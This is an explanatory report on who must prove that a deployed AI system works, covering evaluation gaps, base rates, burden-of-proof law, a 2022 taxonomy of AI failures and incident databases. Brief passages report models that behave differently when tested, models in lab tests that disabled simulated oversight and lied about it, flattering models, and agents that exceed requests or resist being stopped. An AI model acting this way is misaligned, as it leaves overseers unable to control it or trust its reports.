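# Who must show that a deployed AI system works

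## What it means for an AI system to work, and for someone to have to prove it

Hospitals use AI systems to predict which patients will get worse, public agencies use them to look for fraud, and companies use them to drive cars and answer customers. Developers normally test such a system before release and measure how often it is right. The system is then used on patients, claimants and roads that were not part of the test, and quite often nobody knows whether it is still right as often. Somebody could find out, usually at some expense, so the practical question is who has to, and whether the system stays in use until they have.

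The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the first half of this problem, which is that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It has also become more common for general-purpose models (systems such as chatbots that handle many kinds of task) to distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour afterwards.

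A *controlled setting* is a test whose data, users or conditions the tester chooses, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with known answers), a laboratory study or a simulation. *Deployment* is use on real people, cases or tasks, with real consequences. The *developer* builds the system or places it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. These are often different organisations. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a national survey that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Of those, 88% had tools from third-party developers, 75% had tools from the company that supplied their electronic health records, and about half had tools they had built themselves. The same hospital can therefore deploy a tool from an outside developer and also develop its own. When the developer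 is a separate organisation, it may have run the original tests without ever seeing the hospital's patients.

An AI system works, or has *functionality*, if it does what people claim or intend it to do, whether or not its purpose is fair or good. This definition is rough but enough to start with. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried three definitions and found two of them incomplete and the third too broad.

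### Why a good test result may not travel

Medicine has the longest record here. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model linking symptoms to disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) argues that we should normally expect this, and it counts the same hospital at a later date as a new site. The data a model learns from depend on where they were collected, because hospitals differ in the tests their doctors order, the machines they use and the patients they treat.

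A system's measured accuracy depends partly on the patients in the test set, who may differ from those it sees in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that developers' test sets for chest X-ray software may have better images and more cases of obvious, advanced disease than a screening clinic sees, which inflates the reported performance. Lasko and colleagues point out that a model may even perform better at a new site if easy cases are more common there.

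Some results were unsound before the system was deployed. Suppose researchers collect mostly sick patients from one source and mostly healthy ones from another, then number them in order. A model can score well on the test by learning that low numbers mean illness, without learning anything useful. A subtler mistake is to test a model on one question and then use it for another. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model of death from pneumonia, which estimated how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care, although its builders wanted to know who could safely go home. The model correctly rated patients with asthma as low-risk under usual care, since they survived more often than other pneumonia patients because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. They would have been in particular danger if sent home.

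A system's results also depend on its inputs. Raji and colleagues cite a news investigation that found the Las Vegas police had used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which greatly raised the chance of a false match. Other departments uploaded sketches and pictures of celebrities. Although one could blame the officers, Raji and colleagues also count this as a failure of the system, because its designers could have added warnings or made it reject bad pictures. A test on clear photographs would not reveal the problem or settle whether the system was also at fault.

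People also change what they do once a system is deployed. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* notes that a new algorithm can alter clinical practice, which in turn alters the data the algorithm receives. Users may develop automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, or they may stop reading its alerts. A test of the model alone can't detect either problem because it doesn't involve users.

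### What a flag is worth

The remaining reason, a change in how common the condition is, needs some arithmetic, and it is the one that people most often get wrong. Four measures come up constantly:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a system flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct.
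- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.0.

Suppose a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people in a place where 10% of them have the condition, then 10,000 people in a place where 1% do.

| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
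|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (90% of them) | 900 | 90 |
| People without the condition | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False flags (10% of them) | 900 | 990 |
| All flags | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| PPV | 50% | 8.3% |

In general, where *p* is the base rate, the share of people who have the condition:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

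The detector is the same in both columns, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Its AUROC is also the same, because AUROC compares one case with one non-case and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The detector still classifies 90% of the 10,000 people correctly, but in the second place eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. To get back to a PPV of 50% there with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

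Whether 8.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be acceptable if a nurse takes a second look, since the system finds 90 of 100 sick people, but it is a disaster if the agency stops someone's benefits. The calculation is also optimistic, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, and they usually change too. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on external data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 or more in area under the curve.

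An AI system's performance can also decline over time, even if nobody moves the system. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed their tests before deployment, and nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study. From the seventh month onward, their AUROCs were lower than in the original tests, down from 0.82 to 0.78, 0.80 to 0.75, 0.84 to 0.82, and 0.86 to 0.79. The third drop is small enough to be noise, but the others look real.

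AUROC was also slow to reflect the decline. In the two systems that monitored acutely ill patients, it fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, while their calibration (whether a predicted risk of 20% comes true about 20% of the time) was already getting worse. The decline correlated much more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. These correlations come from four systems in one organisation, so they don't show how common such drift is. But even a diligent deployer can find out about it late. For one of the systems, an aid to diagnosis, the confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks to reach the records, and nobody could check the prediction against it until then.

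### The burden of proof

Legal vocabulary fits this problem well because lawyers have long had to decide cases on thin evidence. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished two duties covered by the term *burden of proof*. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be. The Michigan Courts' *Burdens of Proof/Persuasion and Production*, a guide for judges, sets out the three usual levels in American law. A "preponderance of the evidence" means that the evidence for a fact outweighs the evidence against it. "Clear and convincing" evidence must produce a firm belief that the fact is true. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction. A vendor's demonstration on fifty cases might meet a low standard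 and fail a high one, even if everyone agrees on the results.

A *presumption* is something a court takes as true until someone shows otherwise. It moves the duty of producing evidence to the other side. If the law presumes that a computer's output is correct, the person who disputes it has to find evidence that it is wrong.

Who bears the burden of proof can change the outcome of a case, as *Schaffer* suggests. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought their public school district's plan for him was inadequate and sought repayment of his private school fees. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court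 then put the burden back on the party seeking relief, which is the default in American civil law, with some exceptions.

The U.S. Supreme Court also remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie, which is probably true when both sides have brought evidence. With a deployed AI system, the more common problem is that nobody has measured anything, and then the burden of production mostly decides the outcome. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, explain why with a simple model in which two parties both know what the evidence shows and presenting it costs money. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable. The other party presents nothing in either case, because unfavourable evidence can only hurt them and they win without presenting favourable evidence. This holds whatever the standard of proof, which is why Hay and Spier treat burden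 and standard as separate choices.

Their model assumes that the evidence already exists. For AI systems it often does not, since someone would first have to collect local outcomes and compare them with the predictions. The reasoning still applies, and the problem is if anything worse, because a party that wins by staying silent has little reason to run a study that might come out badly.

Hay and Spier also derive a rule for placing the burden. If *X* is the disputed fact, say that a system was faulty, then the claimant should carry the burden when

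$$P(X) \times \text{claimant's cost of showing } X \;<\; P(\text{not } X) \times \text{defendant's cost of showing not-}X$$

Suppose that one such complaint in five is justified, that a claimant would spend $50,000 to prove a fault, and that a developer with the logs at hand would spend $5,000 to prove there was none. Putting the burden on the claimant costs an average of $10,000 per complaint, and putting it on the developer costs $4,000. The rule covers only the expense of the dispute. It leaves out the harm a bad system does in the meantime and the good a useful one would do, and the arguments over who should carry the burden are largely about those. Still, the rule shows why access to evidence matters so much. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that the school district knew more than they did. The Court answered that the statute already gave parents access to the school's records and a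 right to an independent evaluation.

### Before release or after harm

Rules on the burden of proof also differ in when they require proof. Under *proof before release*, a system stays out of use until someone shows that it works well enough. Under *proof after harm*, it stays in use until someone shows that it does not. The two rules can require the same evidence at the same standard, but when there is no evidence, the first keeps the system out of use and the second allows it to stay in use.

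American practice includes both approaches. Raji and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical device software strongly emphasize performance and do not assume it. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against misleading claims about products already on sale without having to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

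Requiring proof before release and requiring it after harm both have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while people may come to harm if governments wait for conclusive data. Proof before release relies mostly on evidence from controlled settings, and all four of Kopanitsa's systems would have passed such a test. Proof after harm relies on individual cases, which don't show how often a system is wrong. In the place with the 1% base rate, the invented detector wrongly flags 990 people. Each of them may be able to show that their own flag was a mistake, but they can't tell from a single case that eleven in twelve flags are mistakes.

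Four parties may have to supply the proof, and some are better placed to do it than others. The developer knows the design and holds the original test results. The deployer has the local inputs and, eventually, the outcomes, but may lack the staff to compare them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems evaluate their models more often than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas. A regulator may be able to demand evidence, or may have to build a case itself. The affected person usually knows little more than that something went wrong. When people with disabilities in Idaho asked how a state formula had cut their Medicaid assistance, officials told their lawyers that the formula was a trade secret, and they had to bring a class action to get it.

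The people affected by an AI system's failure are sometimes the only ones who notice it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that regulations and standards typically give the main responsibility for monitoring to developers and deployers, who have the operational data. It also cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer and deployer may both be unable to detect it, and its discovery then depends entirely on reports from those people.

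## The 2022 taxonomy of AI systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues argue that many deployed AI systems simply do not work, and that critics of AI, like its promoters, take for granted that they do. They call this belief the *functionality assumption*. When an AI system harms someone, the public argument is usually about whether it was biased, opaque or open to abuse. They think this argument often skips the question of whether the system worked.

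"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts in order to warn against them. One example is the widespread fear that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, could steer voters with personality profiles. Its product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" finds that policymakers also assume AI systems work. Auditors of hiring tools usually check the "four-fifths rule", under which a tool should select people from each protected group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely check whether the tool picks good workers, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery would normally pass. A right to an explanation has a similar weakness, since advice on getting a better score is of little use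 if the scores mean nothing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, there was a global push to loosen data-sharing rules so that more people could build AI tools. Critics raised concerns about privacy, security and discrimination, but for some time nobody tested whether the tools worked. Researchers later found them completely unsuitable for clinical deployment.

Most of this is an interpretation of the literature rather than a measurement. Raji and colleagues concede exceptions, such as the EU's draft AI Act, which included performance checks before sale. Their strongest evidence comes from other researchers, who reviewed AI ethics guidelines and found that few mentioned that AI might not work as advertised.

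### Three definitions and 283 cases

Showing that a system does not work requires some idea of what working means. The dictionary definition is "fitness for a product's intended use", which Raji and colleagues find useful but incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. This objection is a bit odd, because a system built for an impossible use is unfit for that use, so the definition seems to give the right answer. But the definition may obscure the fact that the fault lies in the task and that no repair to the product will help.

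"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also considers judging a product by whether it meets the vendor's claims. But a vendor can choose a specification that is too weak for the buyer's problem, so a fraud detector could reach its promised accuracy and still be useless to the agency that bought it. Requiring a system to meet the expectations of everyone with a stake in it would be too broad a test. People expect fairness and privacy as well as accuracy, so every ethical complaint would become a complaint about function.

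Raji and colleagues built their taxonomy by collecting failures and sorting them. They started with the AIAAIC repository, a spreadsheet of AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals, and kept 283 of its more than 800 entries, dated from 2012 to 2021. In each case, someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, not the infrastructure around it. They tagged each case with what had failed or why, met to merge and regroup the tags, and tagged the cases again. This produced ten types of failure in four families. Afterwards they picked well-known cases from the press and research to illustrate the types.

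The method is good for identifying kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are. Journalists write about newsworthy failures, Raji and colleagues then selected the entries for failure, and nobody counted the systems that worked or failed quietly in the same years. So the evidence supports the claim that AI systems fail in at least these ten ways much better than it supports the paper's opening claim that deployed systems "often" do not work.

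| Family | Type | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | The data have no plausible link to the thing predicted |
| | Practically impossible | Nobody has, or can get, the data that the task needs |
| Engineering failures | Design | The specification does not suit the task |
| | Implementation | The plan was reasonable, but someone built or tested it badly |
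| | Missing safety features | Nothing stops a foreseeable failure from doing harm |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | Conditions in use differ from those in development |
| | Adversarial attack | Someone sets out to make the system fail |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Users do something that the designers did not plan for |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | The developer makes untrue claims |
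| | Misrepresented capabilities | The seller offers the product for a purpose it cannot reliably serve |

### Tasks that no system could do

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on software that would infer a person's criminality from their face, "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between a face and a tendency to commit crime is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. If they are right, the task is conceptually impossible, and testing another version of the software would be a waste of time.

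Predictive policing is the main example of a practically impossible task. Crime has a fairly fixed definition, and an accurate record of when and where crimes happen would help to predict it. Raji and colleagues argue that no such record exists or ever will. Some victims report crimes less often than others, police find more crime where they look for it, and some departments' records come from periods of unlawful policing. A model trained on the existing records predicts police activity at least as much as crime.

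A task that is practically impossible for one set of developers may be feasible for another in different circumstances. Raji and colleagues, for example, blame several failures of medical AI on the fragmented, billing-centred records of American hospitals. When IBM built a system to recommend cancer treatments, its developers used synthetic patients instead of real ones, and some of the recommendations were unsafe.

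Raji and colleagues admit that arguments from impossibility can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, and that critics may also need evidence of another kind of failure. Part of the question can be tested, however. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) presents a framework for detecting when an algorithm predicts something other than what its builders intended, with examples from admissions and criminal justice. A policing model that predicted patrols more accurately than crimes would be one such failure.

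If a task is deemed impossible, nobody should try to fix a system built to do it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of how American regulators could handle "Impossible AI", argues for refusing such systems instead of reforming them. It also cites a broader proposal by Wang and colleagues about models that predict individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them. They would presume these models illegitimate until the developers and deployers justify them.

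### Failures in building, using and selling

The example of a design failure comes from Britain, where in 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed cheating on the English tests that foreign students took to support their visa applications. Some candidates had sent other people to take the speaking test for them. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that provided the tests, used voice recognition to look for stand-ins and classed 58% of 58,459 British tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the interior ministry, began to cancel the visas of people with invalid tests, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not yet consulted anyone who had it.

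Experts later disagreed widely about the error rate. According to Times Higher Education's *UK ‘failed to protect’ innocent students in cheating scandal*, a review for the National Union of Students concluded that the software could have been wrong in up to 20% of cases, and the human listeners who checked its results in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert put the margin of error at 1%. ETS had declared about 33,900 tests invalid, so an error rate of 1% among those verdicts would mean about 340 mistakes, and 30% would mean about 10,000. These figures are rough, because the share of wrong accusations also depends on how many candidates cheated, which nobody knew.

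Raji and colleagues call it a design failure because much more effort went into finding cheats than into protecting honest candidates. They concede they can't be sure anyone tuned the software that way.

Idaho's Medicaid formula, which officials had defended as a trade secret, is a failure of implementation. After a court ordered the state to disclose it, the legal director of the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, explained that the builders had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data entry errors and nonsensical figures, then built the formula from the rest. Raji and colleagues also count poor testing as bad implementation, so they put a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis in this category. They cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading AI with clinicians. The median study used four human experts, and more than 90%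 of the studies did not give full access to their data and code.

The taxonomy's example of missing safety features is a smoke and carbon monoxide detector from Nest Labs that people could silence by waving at it. The company found in testing that other movements could also trigger the sensor and switch the alarm off, and it recalled the product in 2014. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, so the error was foreseeable, but the detector had no failsafe.

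The post-deployment family covers systems that fail once they are in use. In one robustness failure, Google's search engine, which used a language model, answered the query "what to do when having a seizure" with a list of things *not* to do, because the model handled negation badly. Adversarial attacks include 3D-printed masks and computer-generated make-up that fool facial recognition. This type has the least evidence of harm in real use, and Raji and colleagues note that critics fault some of the research for studying attacks that real adversaries are unlikely to try. The unsuitable photographs that Las Vegas police fed into their facial recognition system are an unanticipated interaction, since the officers were not trying to make it fail.

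Communication failures can happen even when the engineering is sound. The start-up ScaleFactor told investors and small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. Former employees said that dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors. In a subtler overstatement, Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Outside researchers found that this did not hold when the judges saw whole documents instead of single sentences, or when the human translators were experts.

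Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, is an example of misrepresentation. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California compared members of the U.S. Congress with a database of mugshots, using the default confidence threshold, and got 28 false matches, a disproportionate share of them people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. But its own blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the setting.

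### One case under several types

The types overlap, as the British tests show. One can fault the implementation as well as the design, because ETS had never used the software before. In The PIE News' *Innocent students may have been wrongly removed by UK Home Office*, the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the Home Office for relying on the voice evidence for two years before seeking an independent review. The same article quotes another MP, Stephen Timms, who saw "real doubt" about whether ETS's recordings belonged to the right applicants. If they did not, the wrong people would have been accused even with perfect voice recognition.

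Another missing safety feature was a workable way to contest the result. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but Raji and colleagues note that only a fraction of the winners did so by disproving the accusation. Civil Service World's *Home Office may have deported innocent students after English test scandal* reports that the government forcibly removed 2,500 people it had accused of cheating. Some warning signs could be seen without expertise in voice recognition. Government auditors found thousands of people whose voices had raised suspicion but who had low multiple-choice scores, which would be strange if they had paid for help. The Home Office had not looked into this.

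Raji and colleagues put some cases in two categories. They list Idaho's formula again under missing safety features, because the officials who heard appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. They list Watson, IBM's cancer system, as both a practically impossible task and a misrepresented product. The MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its Watson contract after spending $62 million.

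Overlap between the types does no harm in a list of things that can go wrong. It matters more when someone has to answer for a failure, because the type determines who is responsible. If the English test failure was one of design or implementation, ETS should have had evidence that its method worked before it reported anyone. If the fault was the lack of a review or a proper appeal, the Home Office should have asked for that evidence before it cancelled a visa. Both conclusions seem right, but an investigator who had to choose a single type would hold only one of the two responsible.

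### When people disagree about whether a system works

Raji and colleagues conclude from their cases that people can weigh a product's costs and benefits only if it works, and that a product that does not work does not belong on the market.

This argument is clearly right for a system with no benefits. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, and nobody needs a cost-benefit analysis to reject such a system. But most of the systems in the taxonomy had some benefit. The Nest alarm did detect smoke. The voice recognition software very probably caught many real cheats, since the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* concluded that widespread cheating clearly took place. When people complain that such a system does not work, they mean that it makes too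 many mistakes of some kind. How many is too many depends on how much harm the mistakes do and how much the correct results are worth, so deciding requires the cost-benefit analysis that the argument was supposed to avoid.

Raji and colleagues come close to admitting this. In their discussion of design, they call the choice of which errors to tolerate normative and grant that stakeholders have different expectations of accuracy. They answer that claims about function are at least easier to check than claims about ethics.

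Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that the exams regulator Ofqual fined another English test after problems with an automated system, not necessarily an AI one, led to wrong marks on nearly 100,000 tests. Examiners can mark a test again and compare the results, so the regulator could establish the errors and set a penalty, which came to about £9 for each affected test. In the visa cases, nobody had a reliable record of who had been speaking, which is partly why the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 30%. With Rekognition, both sides could have been right about the software because they were testing it at different thresholds, and the important question was which threshold police departments actually used.

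An accuracy figure would not end every dispute either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that whether an inference is valid depends on the grounds for it, not on predictive accuracy scores. It proposes a "Validity Case", a document that links the evidence for a specific claim to the reliance that evidence permits. For the English tests, "this is the voice of a stand-in" and "this applicant cheated" would be separate claims. The second also needs proof that the recording is the applicant's, a point Timms doubted.

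A system can work and still be objectionable. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when nobody can give comprehensible reasons for them. This is consistent with Raji and colleagues, who present functionality as a first step. But that step is harder than they suggest, because a rule that keeps non-functioning products away from people requires someone to decide beforehand how many errors, and what kinds, count as not functioning.

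### The judgement on highly capable AI

In 2022, Raji and colleagues called it "extremely premature" to worry that an autonomous agent could become so intelligent that humans lose control of it. They argued that anyone who fears AI will work too well is assuming that it works at all.

This judgement no longer holds. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that the length of tasks agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also described laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about what they had done. Severe loss of control has not happened, and the report found that systems at the time lacked the abilities it would require. But it also warned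 that managing the risk could take substantial preparation, which is a good reason to worry about loss of control before it happens.

Even in 2022, the argument had a weakness. It treats working as a single property that a system either has or lacks, but the same model can write excellent code and invent a court case. Raji and colleagues also claim that concerns about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, presume that the industry can already make systems carry out any clearly stated objective, but much of the concern is that it cannot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a system that researchers rewarded for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place at first, and the system learned to go there and ignored the coin when it appeared somewhere else. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation,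 and in the 2022 taxonomy it would be a robustness failure.

Other work in the same tradition has become outdated in the same way. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) used the idea of conceptually impossible tasks to help explain AI hype. Thais also wrote that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were not achievable in the near future, but commercial driverless taxis are now in service.

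The taxonomy itself survives better than the forecast, though unevenly. The examples of weak robustness age fastest, and general gains in capability may have fixed much of the trouble with negation. Practical impossibility can expire too. Language models once knew nothing about events after their training ended, until developers connected them to databases. Conceptual impossibility does not depend on progress in this way, because a more capable model still can't extract information that a face does not contain. (Critics can be mistaken about what it contains, of course.)

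Missing safety features and communication failures depend mostly on what people decide to do with a system. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked elsewhere. A tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A better model would make such mistakes less often, but a company could still deploy it to customers without checking its answers and then deny responsibility for them.

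### Reuse in the International AI Safety Report

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the taxonomy's full table, with permission, in a section on "product functionality issues", and applied it to general-purpose models. Its main example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Some lawyers took this score to mean they could use the model in practice, and faced professional penalties for its errors, such as inaccurate citations. The model ranked much lower when other researchers compared it only with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt. The interim report also found it hard to say which tasks are impossible for a general-purpose model, because the limits of these models keep changing.

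By January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* had renamed the section "reliability issues" and replaced the table with its own three types: made-up content, failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge. It still cited Raji and colleagues for the causes, which it gave as technical limits and misconceptions about what models can do, and added that companies have an incentive to release products before anyone has evaluated them adequately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a different table, with new rows for agents that misuse tools and groups of agents that fail to coordinate. It defines reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends, which is very close to the dictionary definition that Raji and colleagues had found incomplete.

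The change makes sense because a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer can't list them all, let alone design and test for each. A table of typical errors is easier to apply to such a model. But the newer tables sort failures by the model's error, while the 2022 taxonomy mostly sorts them by what people did wrong. For example, the 2026 table lists a brief that cites a non-existent precedent under "hallucination". Raji and colleagues' table would also cover whoever led the lawyer to believe that the model was ready for legal work.

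## Incident databases and the failures of AI agents

The 2022 taxonomy was based on 283 failures, all from one spreadsheet, the AIAAIC repository. It is one of three large public collections of AI *incidents*, which are reported events where an AI system played a part in harm or, on some definitions, near harm. Anyone who wants to show that a kind of system has failed before will probably start with one of these collections, and what they find depends a lot on how cases are added.

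### How a case gets into the records

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and grew into an open, public-interest one, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case for the editors to review. On the submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, they ask especially for cases that caused demonstrable harm or in which secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy.

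The AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. Its editors treat each news story, court filing or official notice as a report, and attach all the reports about one event to a single incident record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editors also leave out benchmark failures and made-up answers that nobody relied on, so the database covers deployment and not controlled settings. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

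The third collection belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the events that concern AI. If the articles about an event get different labels, the event gets the most common one. The monitor is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it may count a story twice if the press returns to it later.

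The collections differ most over near misses. Suppose a factory robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power before it hits anyone. The AI Incident Database counts this as an incident because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot instead detects the fault and shuts itself down, the editors usually leave the event out because a safeguard worked. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". It would class the first case as a hazard, and perhaps the second too. AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an event that "causes or potentially causes harm", but only if the event is sudden and has become public.

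*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but found no consensus on the definition of an incident as of July 2025. Even an agreed definition can be hard to apply to a news story. An early classification of 100 cases on the AI Incident Database's website lists 41 as having caused harm, 15 as near misses, and 44 as unclear or unknown.

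### Causes and harms

Researchers classify incidents either by their cause or by the harm they did. The *Goals, Methods, and Failures* taxonomy covers causes: what a system was for, what technology it used and which technical fault made it misbehave. Each label is marked as "known" or "potential". MIT's AI Risk Repository has a simpler causal taxonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, it has three attributes: whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the result was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

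Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts harms into categories such as damage to health, financial loss and violation of privacy, and separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven areas of risk. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, used AIAAIC's records to build a scheme that they hope the public will use to identify and report violations.

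If a driverless car hits a cyclist at night, a journalist can report the injury the same day. The cause might be a shortage of night-time images in the training data, but only someone with access to the data can confirm that. This is a problem for whoever has the burden of proof, because the cause usually determines who should answer for the harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident View* lists possible causes for the incidents in the database, but a language model infers them from the submitted reports.

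The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace agent incidents to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools available, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. To tell which of these applied, an investigator needs activity logs and details of the system and its tools, which public databases do not systematically collect. Even the developer may be unsure of the cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model overly flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem.

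### Twelve ways in which agents fail people

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used public incident records to study what goes wrong between agents and the people who use or encounter them. On 17 June 2026, AIAAIC held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505, for a total of 3,754. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, including 29 duplicates. They checked the remaining 950 against the original sources and excluded 255, most often because the system was not an agent, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

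Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly, so their 695 incidents include a chatbot that invented newspaper articles as well as coding agents that deleted files. They labelled 453 incidents *low autonomy*, meaning the user was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 *high autonomy*, meaning the system took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched.

Two of the researchers began with 200 randomly chosen incidents, described what had failed in each, and grouped the descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes, divided into three stages. An incident can show several modes, so the counts for the modes add up to more than the 695 incidents.

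| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| | They cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | They cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | They cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | It goes beyond what they asked for | 170 | 91 |
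| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| | Someone sees the problem but has no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and fails | 25 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
| | Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
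| | People come to depend on the agent unhealthily | 49 | 5 |

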